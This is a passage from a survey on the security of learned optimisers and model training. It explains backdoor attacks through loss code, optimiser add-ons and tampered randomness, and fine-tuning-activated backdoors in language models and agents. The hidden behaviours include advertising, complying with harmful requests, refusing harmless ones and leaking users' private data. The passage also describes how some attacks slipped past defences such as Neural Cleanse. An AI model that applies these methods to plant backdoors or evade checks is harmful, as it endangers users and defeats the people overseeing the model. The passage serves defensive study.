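This has the same form as J, but it acts directly on the model instead of on an optimiser. A bad choice of α₀ and α₁ would ruin either the model or the backdoor, and the attacker cannot adjust them later. The code therefore computes a balance between them during training, using the gradients of the two losses.

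These are some of their results. "Success" is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Ordinary accuracy without and with attack | Success without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
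| Count the faces in a photograph | One pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

The face-counting model shows that hidden behaviour can be very different from anything the owner trained the model to do. The film-review model is also worrying because anyone who mentions the director Ed Wood triggers its backdoor without meaning to.

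The attack also evaded the defences of the time. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for an unusually small patch that makes the model put any picture in the same class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a third loss term that trained the model to resist such patches. The smallest patch Neural Cleanse then found was larger than the one for a clean model, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

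They proposed their own defence, which detects extra loss terms by checking the computational graph, the record of calculations that leads to the loss. Each extra term requires another pass through the model, which changes the graph. An expert can check and sign the correct graph in advance, and the training program can compare the actual graph with it at every step. The defence assumes that nobody can tamper with the signed graph and that the attacker controls only the loss code and has no access to the optimiser. A malicious learned optimiser would break the second assumption. It acts after the program has computed the loss and the gradients, so the graph would still match the signed version.

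### Code next to the optimiser

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, which comes closest to the optimiser itself. It uses a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs and trains neural networks. Such add-ons are common because they make models run faster on particular chips. During training, this one can read and change the gradients after the program computes them and before the optimiser uses them.

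The add-on strengthens a backdoor that would otherwise be too weak to work. An accomplice puts at least one poisoned image in the training data, marked with a faint pattern that only the add-on can recognise. When the add-on finds the image, it removes the pattern, repeats the image in many later batches, and multiplies the gradient on those batches by five. With one poisoned image, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on three image datasets. Without the add-on, a standard attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 0.9% of the time, even with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

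A learned optimiser could exaggerate some gradients too, but the other steps would be harder. It has no access to the pictures, so it could not recognise the poisoned one directly or show it to the model again. It also receives only one gradient per batch, which mixes the contributions of all the pictures. This attack also needs a poisoned picture, so strictly speaking the training data do contain the behaviour, though in an amount so small that nobody would expect it to matter.

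### Tampered randomness

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor without altering the training algorithm or the data. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company wants to be able to get any rejected application approved by changing it slightly.

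The proof concerns a simple kind of model:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key. Adding the key to any input x shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. The whole sum then changes sign, whatever weights wᵢ the honest training finds, and "reject" becomes "approve".

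Goldwasser and colleagues showed that any efficient method for telling the tampered random numbers from honest ones, even with the complete model and the training data, would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The bank could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but this wouldn't expose the tampering, because the company did run that algorithm on that data and could supply a valid proof. To prevent the tampering, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or have several independent parties generate them together.

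The theorem covers models whose random features stay fixed, whereas most neural networks start from random weights and train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive such training. Their second construction, which adds a hidden check for a digital signature to the model, works for any classifier and survives further gradient descent. However, this backdoor is provably hidden only from someone who queries the model, and a person who inspects the weights might find it.

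Neither result is about learned optimisers, but they show that proving how a model was trained does not prove that it is safe. The same gap would exist if the agreed algorithm were a malicious update rule, because the supplier could give a genuine proof that every step followed the rule.

### How a bad optimiser could reach users

Janson and colleagues designed the PyLO library so that a researcher can change a few lines of code to replace Adam with a learned optimiser that someone else trained. The library downloads the optimiser's weights, θ, from Hugging Face Hub, where people already share language and image models. Its developers want others to publish optimisers for particular tasks there too.

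Nothing suggests that any of the optimisers they distribute is malicious. But an attacker could upload an attractive new one, take over a trusted supplier's account, or upload one under a name that people might mistake for a well-known one. Rahaman and colleagues describe similar routes for software packages, and attackers have already used some of these routes.

People currently have only a modest incentive to download a learned optimiser from a stranger. When Janson and colleagues trained a language model with 355 million parameters, the learned optimiser VeLO reached a loss of 2.89, compared with 2.91 for Adam. On a standard image task, VeLO's accuracy was about one percentage point higher. A clearer advantage would presumably attract more users and make an attack more worthwhile.

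Shared files can also carry ordinary malware, since some file formats let a file run code as it loads. Safer formats and malware scanners help against that, but a scanner would not detect a malicious θ, because the harm would come from its numerical values rather than from hidden code.

### What the available checks would miss

A user can first check provenance: where the file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. A digital signature can reveal a file swapped on the website. It does not help if the original supplier is dishonest, or if someone corrupted the outer objective before the supplier signed the result. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point about signed software, where the signature identifies the package but does not show what it does to a model's gradients and weights.

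Publishing the meta-training code would let others inspect the objective and, for a small optimiser, repeat the run, though hardly anyone could afford to repeat VeLO's.

Another option is to train the same model again with a standard optimiser and compare the two models. This would expose an optimiser that makes models clearly worse, but it would probably miss a good backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. For example, the object-recognition model with the nine-pixel backdoor scored 65.3% with and without the attack. Guards that compare losses during training would miss such a backdoor for the same reason.

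Comparing individual answers is more sensitive, but it raises false alarms. *Same Error, Different Function* points out that two untampered optimisers can produce models that have the same overall error but disagree on many inputs. Disagreement is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. The comparison also doubles the amount of training, and a user who has already trained a model with Adam could use that model instead.

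Comparing the optimisers on a small model first would take less compute, but a malicious rule could pass this test by behaving well until it is used on its real target. The 2019 rule received the size of each block of weights and the training step, which would be enough to distinguish a large model from a small one and late training from early training. Continuing to train the suspect model with Adam might weaken a backdoor, but clean fine-tuning often left backdoors in place in the federated experiments, and some attacks use fine-tuning to activate one.

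The remaining check is to work out what the learned update rule does. Maheswaranathan and colleagues developed two tools for this. The first plots the change in a weight against the gradient. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line through zero. Clipping flattens the line at both ends, and momentum shifts the whole line up or down. The second finds the internal states the optimiser settles into when the gradient stays constant, and examines how it behaves near them.

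These tools would probably catch the toy attack. A rule that keeps changing weights whose gradient is zero would at first look like one with momentum, which can also change a weight when its current gradient is zero. An analyst could tell them apart by holding the gradient at zero until ordinary momentum would have faded, because the malicious updates would continue.

This analysis could miss a subtler attack. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied the states that their optimisers reached in typical training runs, so a reaction to a rare combination of inputs might never have come up. Their optimisers also had only one input, the gradient, which makes the plots easy to draw. The rule in the noise experiment had about sixteen inputs, and VeLO has about thirty for each weight. Even on small problems, the optimisers' behaviour became more complicated as the task became more realistic. On three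 of the four tasks, the optimiser settled into one state and one or two simple patterns explained its momentum, but on handwritten digits it could settle into many different states and several patterns contributed at once. The researchers say they still lack a complete account of how the mechanisms fit together.

Even a complete account of the update rule would describe only how it changes one weight at a time. A backdoor would come from the combined effect of millions of small updates on a particular network and dataset, so an analyst could find each update reasonable and still miss the backdoor.

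## Can learned optimisers be made to fail, and what keeps them in check?

A learned optimiser that hasn't been tampered with can also ruin a model if someone gives it a problem unlike those in its meta-training. An attacker can do this by influencing the data, without changing θ. The simplest failure is an update step that is too large.

### When a good step size becomes a bad one

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is

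f(w) = (L/2)w²

The best value of w is 0, and L measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is Lw, so a gradient step of size a turns w into

w − aLw = (1 − aL)w

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − aL. If L ranged from 1/3 to 1 in meta-training, a step size of 1.5 would be sensible to learn, because it at least halves the error every time. At L = 2, the multiplier is −2, so the error doubles in size with every step and is 1,024 times its starting size after ten steps. Training diverges whenever aL is above 2, which for this step size means any L above 1.33.

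In linear regression with one input, L is the average of the squared inputs, so multiplying every input by the square root of 2 doubles it. Even an innocent switch from kilograms to pounds would raise L nearly fivefold. Rescaling each input to a standard size before training only partly prevents such increases. With two uncorrelated inputs of standard size, L is 1. If an attacker makes the second input a copy of the first, L rises to 2, although both columns still look normal.

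Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, tested a similar change on logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. They learned a schedule of step sizes and momentum values from one set of problems, then multiplied all the inputs by 1.25, which raises L by 56%. The ordinary learned schedules solved more of the original problems than any alternative they tried. On the rescaled problems, longer schedules did no better on average than short ones, and the share of problems solved to a loose tolerance peaked at a short schedule and then fell.

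Learned optimisers can work on unfamiliar problems. In *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (2026), learned settings for a solver handled every test problem that was five to ten times larger than those in training, and were still 1.76 to 12.5 times faster than the best hand-tuned settings. However, these test problems were not designed to cause failure.

### Building a margin into the rule

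Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, used this kind of analysis to design a more stable learned optimiser. They split each update into a standard step of size α and a learned step of size p. For a single weight, their stability condition is

−α ≤ p ≤ 2/L − α

If p falls below −α, the combined step goes uphill. The standard step protects against this. When α is 0.5, for example, a learned step of −0.2 does no harm because the combined step is still 0.3. But the combined step must also stay below 2/L, so adding the standard step lowers the upper limit on the learned step from 2/L to 2/L − α.

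Their optimiser, STAR, makes three changes to an earlier learned rule with 197 parameters. It adds a standard step, based on Adam and momentum, whose size the network can adjust. During meta-training, a penalty keeps the network's own parameters small, which discourages very large outputs. STAR also divides the learned step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In the one-weight example, dividing the step by the square root of L would raise the point of divergence from L = 1.33 to L = 1.78, but would not remove it.

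Harrison and colleagues meta-trained both rules on runs of 2,000 steps. The earlier rule diverged on longer runs, while STAR remained stable for almost 100 times as many steps. They then used a version of STAR, meta-trained only on a small network learning from pictures of clothing, to train a language model with 175 times as many parameters. STAR kept lowering the loss, but the earlier rule diverged.

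STAR's success on new tasks depended on choosing the right penalty strength. The stability condition also applies only to losses shaped like the one in the example. Harrison and colleagues point out that real networks often train close to the upper limit, so a small increase in curvature could matter. Celo2, which rescales every update to a standard size, should limit the damage in a similar way.

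### Altered inputs can move the minimum

An attacker can also leave the optimiser stable and change the answer it converges to. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked and colleagues, 2025) studies optimisers that run afresh for each new input, such as a program that reconstructs a signal from a few measurements. Given an input x, the program looks for the answer s that minimises an objective F(x, s). If an attacker adds a small change δ to the input, the program minimises F(x + δ, s) instead. Even if it finds the new minimum exactly, it may return a bad answer because the minimum has moved.

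Suppose a sensor records a quantity s at a hundredth of its true size, so that x = 0.01s, and a program recovers s by minimising (x − 0.01s)². If an attacker changes x by 0.01, the estimate of s changes by 1. This happens with any optimiser that finds the minimum, whether designed by hand or learned. Sofer and colleagues prove more generally that, in problems with many measurements, the worst small change moves the answer furthest when some combination of the unknowns barely affects the measurements.

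They attacked four hand-designed optimisers on three tasks, with full knowledge of the target each time:

- The first task was to recover a list of 1,500 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 256 measurements. The altered measurements looked almost identical to the originals, but ISTA, a form of gradient descent that pushes small values to zero, converged more slowly and to a substantially different answer. ADMM, which splits the same problem into easier parts, was also vulnerable.
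- In the second task, a program separated photographs of a person's face into an expressionless image and the changes due to expression. After changes to the photographs that were hardly visible, the eyes and mouth came out blurred.
- The third task was to choose the settings of a radio transmitter with 12 antennas. One attack reduced the data rate as much as raising the background noise by over 50% would have done.

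Some of the radio attacks made large changes to the channel measurements. The largest changed them by about a third, and the comparison with background noise used an attack nearly as large.

### Does learning make an optimiser more vulnerable?

These results show that an optimiser can be vulnerable without being learned, since all four were hand-designed. Sofer and colleagues then used deep unfolding to test what learning adds. This method fixes the number of steps, treats each step as a layer of a neural network, and trains the settings of every step.

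A simplified version of their analysis shows how those settings matter. Suppose each step computes

new s = m·s + b·x

If the attacker changes x by δ, the first step changes s by bδ. The second step carries over m times that change and adds another bδ. After T steps, the total change is

b(1 + m + … + m^(T−1))δ

With m = 0.5 and b = 0.5, five steps change the answer by 0.97δ. If training raises m to 0.9, the change grows to 2.05δ. Training that rewards only accuracy on clean inputs provides no incentive to keep this change small.

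In the experiments, the unfolded version of ISTA, with five learned steps, was more sensitive to altered inputs than ISTA itself, while the unfolded version of ADMM, with six, was less sensitive than ADMM. The ISTA comparison does not isolate the effect of learning, because ordinary ISTA ran until it converged while the learned version stopped after five steps.

Adversarial training, which here meant adjusting the settings to withstand the most harmful small changes to the inputs, made both optimisers less sensitive to such changes than their ordinary learned and hand-designed versions. On clean inputs, the robust version of ISTA lost about a tenth as much accuracy as it would have lost under attack. When Sofer and colleagues trained it against only smaller changes, it did as well as ordinary ISTA. Of the three versions of ADMM, the robust one did worst on clean inputs.

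The training objective therefore seems to matter more than whether an optimiser is learned. Divergence is a partial exception, because a person who knows the largest possible L can rule it out by choosing a step size below 2/L, while ordinary meta-training includes no such limit. But tuning a step size by trial and error on one set of problems carries the same risk.

### A guard that compares losses

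One way to keep a learned optimiser in check is to run a trusted one beside it. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, do this with a very short rule. From the current weights, the learned optimiser proposes new weights y and the trusted one proposes z. The guard keeps y if

F(y) < F(z)

where F is the loss, and otherwise keeps z.

In the one-weight example with L = 2 and w = 1, the learned step size of 1.5 would move the weight to −2, where the loss is 4. A trusted optimiser with a step size of 0.25 would move it to 0.5, where the loss is 0.25, so the guard keeps the trusted update. At L = 1, the learned update would move the weight to −0.5 and the trusted one to 0.75. The guard keeps the learned update because its loss is lower.

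The convergence proof assumes that L limits how sharply the loss curves and that the loss curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction, a property called strong convexity. Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a step size of 1/L removes at least a fraction μ/L of the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The guard never keeps anything worse than the trusted proposal. After k steps, therefore,

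excess loss ≤ (1 − μ/L)^k × initial excess loss

This holds however bad the learned optimiser is, but it fails if the trusted step is too long. If an attacker raises L to 10, the trusted step of 0.25 turns a weight of 1 into −1.5, and the learned step turns it into −14. The guard keeps −1.5, the better of the two, but the error still grows by half with each step.

Computing the loss on the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so the researchers' version lets each optimiser take ten steps, then compares the two results on ten fresh batches of data. It waits ten steps because their learned optimiser often raises the loss at first, then lowers it quickly, and a guard that checked every step would reject it. The method needs roughly twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary training, plus two extra loss calculations per step, though the two optimisers can run in parallel.

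The learned optimiser in the tests was meta-trained on a small network that recognised handwritten digits. On that task, it was faster than gradient descent for about 1,000 steps and then began to diverge. The guarded version kept the fast start and switched to gradient descent when the learned optimiser went wrong. On a different type of network with harder images, the learned optimiser diverged almost at once, and so did a version with an older, more complicated guard. The new guard relied on gradient descent from the start and performed about as well as gradient descent alone. In one test on a simple two-dimensional dataset, the guarded version eventually outperformed both the learned optimiser and gradient descent.

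The guard can choose the worse proposal when its estimates of the loss are noisy. On another simple dataset, the loss began to rise again after 20,000 steps. By then it was so low that random differences between batches were larger than the difference between the two proposals. Vítků and colleagues fixed this by letting both optimisers take more steps between checks and comparing them on more batches. The convergence proof assumes an exact comparison, so it doesn't cover such errors. An attacker who could choose the comparison batches might cause these errors deliberately, although nobody tested this.

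Adam alone often did better in the long run than the guarded optimiser with plain gradient descent as its trusted part. Using Adam as the trusted part improved the results considerably, but the guarantee holds only if the trusted part provably converges.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of steps

A guarantee of eventual convergence is little use to a drone that must choose its next move within milliseconds. A guard that checks every step can also reject good sequences. Suppose the loss is

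½w₁² + 2w₂²

and both weights start at 1, which gives a loss of 2.5. A step of size 1 brings w₁ to 0 but sends w₂ to −3, so the loss jumps to 18. A second step of size 0.25 then brings w₂ to 0 and solves the problem exactly. The danger is that this pair of steps depends on the curvature. If the curvature for w₂ were 8 instead of 4, the same two steps would leave w₂ seven times as far from its best value as at the start.

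Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, therefore put a limit on the result of the whole sequence. They learn only a step size and a momentum value for each step, plus a few fixed settings in some cases. For the simplest problems, the guarantee after K steps is

excess loss ≤ γ × (distance from the starting point to the solution)²

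A separate optimisation problem, called the performance estimation problem, calculates γ by finding the worst function of a given type for that exact sequence. Training then minimises the ordinary average loss, plus a penalty whenever γ exceeds a target the user picks.

One of their tests used logistic regression to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to each of two levels. Nesterov's method is a standard hand-designed form of gradient descent with momentum, and it is also used after the learned schedules end.

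| Method | γ | Steps to 0.01 | Steps to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method | 0.011 | 60 | 484 |
| Learned, no penalty | No limit | 23 | 31 |
| Learned, weak guarantee | 0.772 | 26 | 39 |
| Learned, stronger guarantee | 0.219 | 27 | 101 |

Even the stronger learned guarantee is about 20 times looser than that of Nesterov's method, but both robust schedules are much faster than Nesterov's method on typical problems. The performance lost by training for robustness varies. In a drone-control test, this training made the guarantee 21 times tighter and left the quality of the solutions about the same.

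The benefit was clearest on a signal-recovery task much like the one Sofer and colleagues attacked. When the researchers tripled the variance of the hidden signals after training, the learned schedules without a guarantee diverged, and their excess loss ended at least 100 million times larger than it started. After 30 steps, the robust schedule's excess loss was one-sixth that of Nesterov's method. The change in variance did not affect the curvature L, so checking L would not have detected it.

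For signal recovery, the guarantee covers every set of measurements, including ones an attacker has altered. But it only limits how far the optimiser's output can be from the altered problem's solution, which may itself be far from the original problem's solution. For logistic regression, the guarantee covers only datasets whose L is no larger than the largest in training, so an attacker can push a dataset outside the guarantee by scaling up the inputs. A user could check for this by calculating L for each new dataset and rescaling the data when L is too large.

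The method needed only ten training problems in each test and adds no checks when the optimiser runs. The extra computation comes during training, which must solve the worst-case problem at every update. That problem grows with the number of steps but not with the number of unknowns. The method also requires convex problems, where any local minimum is a global one, so it doesn't cover training a neural network.

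### Guarantees outside the training distribution

Preparing for the worst function of a given type can be too cautious, because that function may never occur. Ranjan and colleagues instead prepare for the worst distribution of problems within a chosen distance of the training set. The distance measures how far the training examples would have to move, on average, to become the new ones. A distance of zero gives ordinary meta-training, and a large enough distance is equivalent to preparing for the worst function of the type. With high probability, the average loss on new problems is below a limit the method calculates, even if those problems come from a different distribution within the chosen distance.

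On the logistic regression problems with inputs multiplied by 1.25, the robust schedules solved every problem to a tolerance of 0.001, while the ordinary learned schedules solved almost none. The robust schedules solved fewer of the unchanged problems than the ordinary ones did, but more than schedules designed for the worst case.

This result seems to fall outside the guarantee. The guarantee applies to problems with L below a fixed limit, which the researchers set at the largest L in training. Multiplying the inputs by 1.25 raised L by 56%, so most of the new problems were probably over the limit.

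The distance that the theory supports is also hard to use. In the general bound, it shrinks with the number of training problems N roughly as N^(−1/q), where q grows with the square of the number of steps. For ten steps of gradient descent, q is 89, so halving the distance would take about 2⁸⁹ times as many training problems. Ranjan and colleagues mention sharper bounds, but they chose the distance in their experiments by testing several values on held-out problems. Like Sambharya and colleagues, they must solve a large problem at every training update, so they consider the method practical only for moderate numbers of steps. The method also covers only lists of step sizes and similar numbers, so it would not apply to a neural network like VeLO.

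*L2O-CCG* (Zhou, Drgoňa and Dvorkin, 2026) obtains a different guarantee by keeping the limits that might change separate from the learned optimiser. The task is to control a building's heating and cooling when some physical properties, such as heat flow between rooms, are uncertain. The learned optimiser searches for the most costly combination of these properties, using gradients but no direct description of which combinations are possible. A separate formula moves each proposed combination back into the permitted range, so a user can change the range without retraining the optimiser.

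They prove that the extra error depends on how much the range has changed, and that the change adds no error as long as the search stays away from the edges of both the old and new ranges. The proof assumes that nothing else about the problem changes and that small changes in the learned optimiser's inputs cause only limited changes in its output. An attacker who altered the gradients would violate the first assumption.

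The method took between 0.7 and 9.3 seconds on four versions of the task, compared with 84 to 833 seconds for a conventional method. Its final costs differed from the conventional method's by 0.2% to 6.2%, and were lower on two versions. An exact solver calculates the true cost of each proposed combination. But the solver checks only the combinations that the learned search finds, so the program may stop too early if the search misses a worse one.

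Another approach is to let the optimiser adapt. *M-L2O* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a method similar to MAML to give the optimiser a starting θ that needs only five updates to suit an unfamiliar kind of problem. Adapting to data from an untrusted source would give an attacker another chance to poison θ. The paper's analysis suggests that adapting on problems similar to the training ones can work better than adapting on problems similar to the new ones, which would avoid some of that risk. However, its bound on the effect of differences between tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps.

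Most of these guarantees cover convex problems and short lists of learned numbers. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) calls formal performance guarantees for learned optimisers an open challenge.

### What a normal loss can hide

These safeguards limit how badly a learned optimiser can perform, but one designed to tamper with the model may perform well. The earlier toy rule, which adds 0.01 to any weight whose gradient is zero, makes the model respond to a trigger without changing the training loss. If the rule also trains the other weights slightly faster than gradient descent, its proposed updates will have the lower loss, and a loss-based guard will accept them along with the hidden change.

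Penalising large weights in the loss would help here. With a penalty of 0.001 times the square of each weight, a hidden weight of 10 would add 0.1 to the loss, and the guard would probably start rejecting the rule's proposals before the weight grew that large. The gradient-descent schedules of Sambharya and colleagues and of Ranjan and colleagues would block the toy attack altogether. Their updates only add multiples of past gradients, so a weight whose gradient is always zero never moves.

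On a strongly convex problem, a low enough loss also leaves little room to hide anything in the weights, because only one set of weights reaches the minimum and any set with nearly the same loss must be close to it. But in neural networks, very different sets of weights, some of them with a backdoor, can fit the same data about equally well.

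## Can a model be prepared so that later training turns it harmful?

MAML searches for starting weights from which a little training produces a good model. An attacker can use the same search to find starting weights from which a little training produces a harmful one. Once the attacker publishes such a model, the user's own training completes the attack, so the attacker doesn't need access to the user's data, optimiser or computer.

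A model prepared to turn harmful after later training would pass safety tests on the published version, and many users rely on those tests. Reptile's sine-wave example was a harmless case of the same effect.

### A safe spot with harmful surroundings

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever one of its weights, w, is above 1, and training on almost any ordinary dataset raises w by about 0.3. A normal model with w at 0 ends at about 0.3 and stays harmless. If an attacker releases a model with w at 0.9, it behaves well until a user's training raises w to about 1.2. The attacker doesn't need the user's data, only a good guess about whether ordinary training raises or lowers w. But a user whose training raises w by only 0.05, or lowers it, won't trigger the harmful behaviour.

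A real network has far too many weights for anyone to find such a point by hand. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, searched for one in language models with an attack called FAB, short for "finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors". At each step of the attacker's training, FAB copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. It then adjusts θ to lower

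a × D(θ) + b × H(φ) + c × H(θ + ε)

φ is the copy's weights after those 50 steps, and H is low when a model shows the hidden behaviour. D measures how much the outputs of the model with weights θ differ from a normal model's, so the first term keeps the released model looking normal. The last term adds random noise ε to θ and is low when the resulting model also shows the hidden behaviour. The attacker cannot know the user's settings, so the noise represents the many directions in which real training might move the weights.

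An exact gradient would require differentiating through all 50 steps. FAB instead uses a shortcut from MAML, computing the gradient of H at φ and applying it directly to θ. The simulated training still takes a lot of compute, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The first term needs careful weighting. In one test, the hidden behaviour was refusing harmless requests. With too little weight on D, the model already refused 95.8% of them before fine-tuning. With too much, it refused only 22.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 83.4% at a better setting.

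### What FAB achieved

Gloaguen and colleagues tried to hide three behaviours: mentioning a fast-food chain in ordinary answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. Acting as the user, they then fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on a clean dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers with the hidden behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
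|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Advertising | Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 3.2, 1B | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | Not tested |
| Refusing harmless requests | Phi-2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | Not tested |

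Untampered models almost never produced advertising, but fine-tuning does weaken their safeguards. The untampered 3B model complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before training on code and 42.7% afterwards, so FAB accounts for only about half of the 89.9% in the table.

The attack also weakened some ordinary abilities. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the loss as small, but the 3B model's score on a mathematics test fell from 68.5% to 56.4%, a drop that anyone comparing the model with the original might notice.

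Fine-tuning on general instructions hardly activated the advertising or the refusals. The researchers think these behaviours conflict with the user's task, since a dataset full of direct, helpful answers trains the model not to advertise or refuse. Complying with harmful requests conflicts less with that task, and the model did so in more than half of its answers.

Conflict may not be the whole explanation, because the attacker had also simulated fine-tuning on a version of the same general dataset. When the researchers ran FAB with simulated fine-tuning on code, mathematics or medical questions instead, the advertising was in each case weakest for users who fine-tuned on that same dataset. The general dataset worked by far the best against users of the other three, so the attacker gains nothing by guessing the user's task.

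### The user's settings matter a great deal

Gloaguen and colleagues call FAB robust to the user's choices, but their figures for advertising in the 1B model only partly support this. Each row changes one setting and gives the percentage of answers that contain the advertisement. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

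| User's setting | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Step size rises gradually at the start | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Step size cut to a fifth | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Step size doubled | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Adafactor as optimiser | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

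The hidden behaviour survives long training well, but most other changes reduce it to a few per cent or less, which is still more than a clean model would show. The settings in the default row resemble the standard settings of a popular training library, so many users may be fine-tuning in the way that suits the attacker.

Both the simulated training and the noise contribute. Without the noise term, the default figure for medical questions falls from 43.6% to 10.8%. Noise without simulated training has almost no effect. Simulating one step instead of 50 also fails, and the advertisement appears in under 1% of answers.

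Newer experiments show that the attack works on larger models and on agents. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) poisoned language-model agents so that fine-tuning would make them take harmful actions, such as sending a user's private information to a stranger. They hid three kinds of harm in each agent. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary tool-use examples, harmful actions rose from 1.0% to 98.7% for a 4B model and from 0.3% to 97.3% for an 8B model. The agents also misused tools that the attacker had not used. On a separate benchmark, the 4B agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 27% to 89%.

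The same might not happen in the largest models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, retested BadEdit, an attack that edits a backdoor directly into a model's weights. Its inventors had reported near-perfect success on GPT-2, but on six combinations of newer models and tasks, it succeeded at most 40% of the time, and hardly at all on three of them.

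### Hiding a visual trigger

Fine-tuning alone switches on the harmful behaviour in FAB's basic version, whereas *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) also needs a trigger in the input. It was designed for vision encoders, networks that extract features from images and that users fine-tune for tasks such as finding tumours.

The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder on pictures like the user's. They then design a pattern that has no effect on the original encoder but makes the fine-tuned copies predict the attacker's target class. Next, they train the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together. Finally, they train the encoder to ignore the pattern and publish it. When the user fine-tunes the published encoder, it stops ignoring the pattern.

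FAB combines its objectives in a single loss and needs no knowledge of the user's task, whereas a Poison-then-Hide attacker has to know the kind of task and collect suitable pictures. But the Poison-then-Hide backdoor survives fine-tuning of the whole encoder on a task quite unlike its original one. On satellite photographs, it worked on 0.01% of pictures before the user's fine-tuning and 87.1% afterwards. FAB, transferred to the same encoder, worked on 97.3% before fine-tuning, when it should have stayed hidden, and only 22.4% afterwards. These results are weak evidence of how FAB performs on language models, for which it was designed.

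Learning the ordinary task seems important. Encoders that had learned it better before the hiding stage kept a stronger backdoor after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the ordinary task, so the user's training cannot easily erase one without damaging the other. However, learning the task isn't sufficient, since an older attack, Hibernated Backdoor, also learned it fairly well but ended at 12.3%.

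The attack can work when the attacker's pictures come from a different collection than the user's. With aerial photographs from another source, the pattern switched 87.5% of pictures from other classes to "parking lot" on one encoder, and 48.9% and 39.7% on two others. But the rate was only 0.04% when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user trained on handwritten digits, even though both tasks have the same ten classes.

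Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, mostly on the satellite task. "Success" below means the share of marked pictures that the model put in the attacker's class.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs possible triggers | Flagged no released encoders and one of five fine-tuned ones, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Reconstructs triggers from the encoder alone | Flagged none |
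| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate | 60.5% success after fine-tuning |
| MIMIC | Trains a replacement with help from a reference encoder | Under 4% success at first, up to 47.5% after fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and trains against it | 81.5% success after fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Filters out suspicious pictures | Rejected 79–89% of clean pictures |
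| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs and repairs triggers in CLIP models | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut success to 2.2%, with 95.1% ordinary accuracy |

Two of the failed defences, Fine-Pruning and MIMIC, appear to work until the user trains the model again, so testing a cleaned model once is not enough if training will continue. CLIP-Inspector works, but only for one family of models.

### Models that keep learning from their inputs

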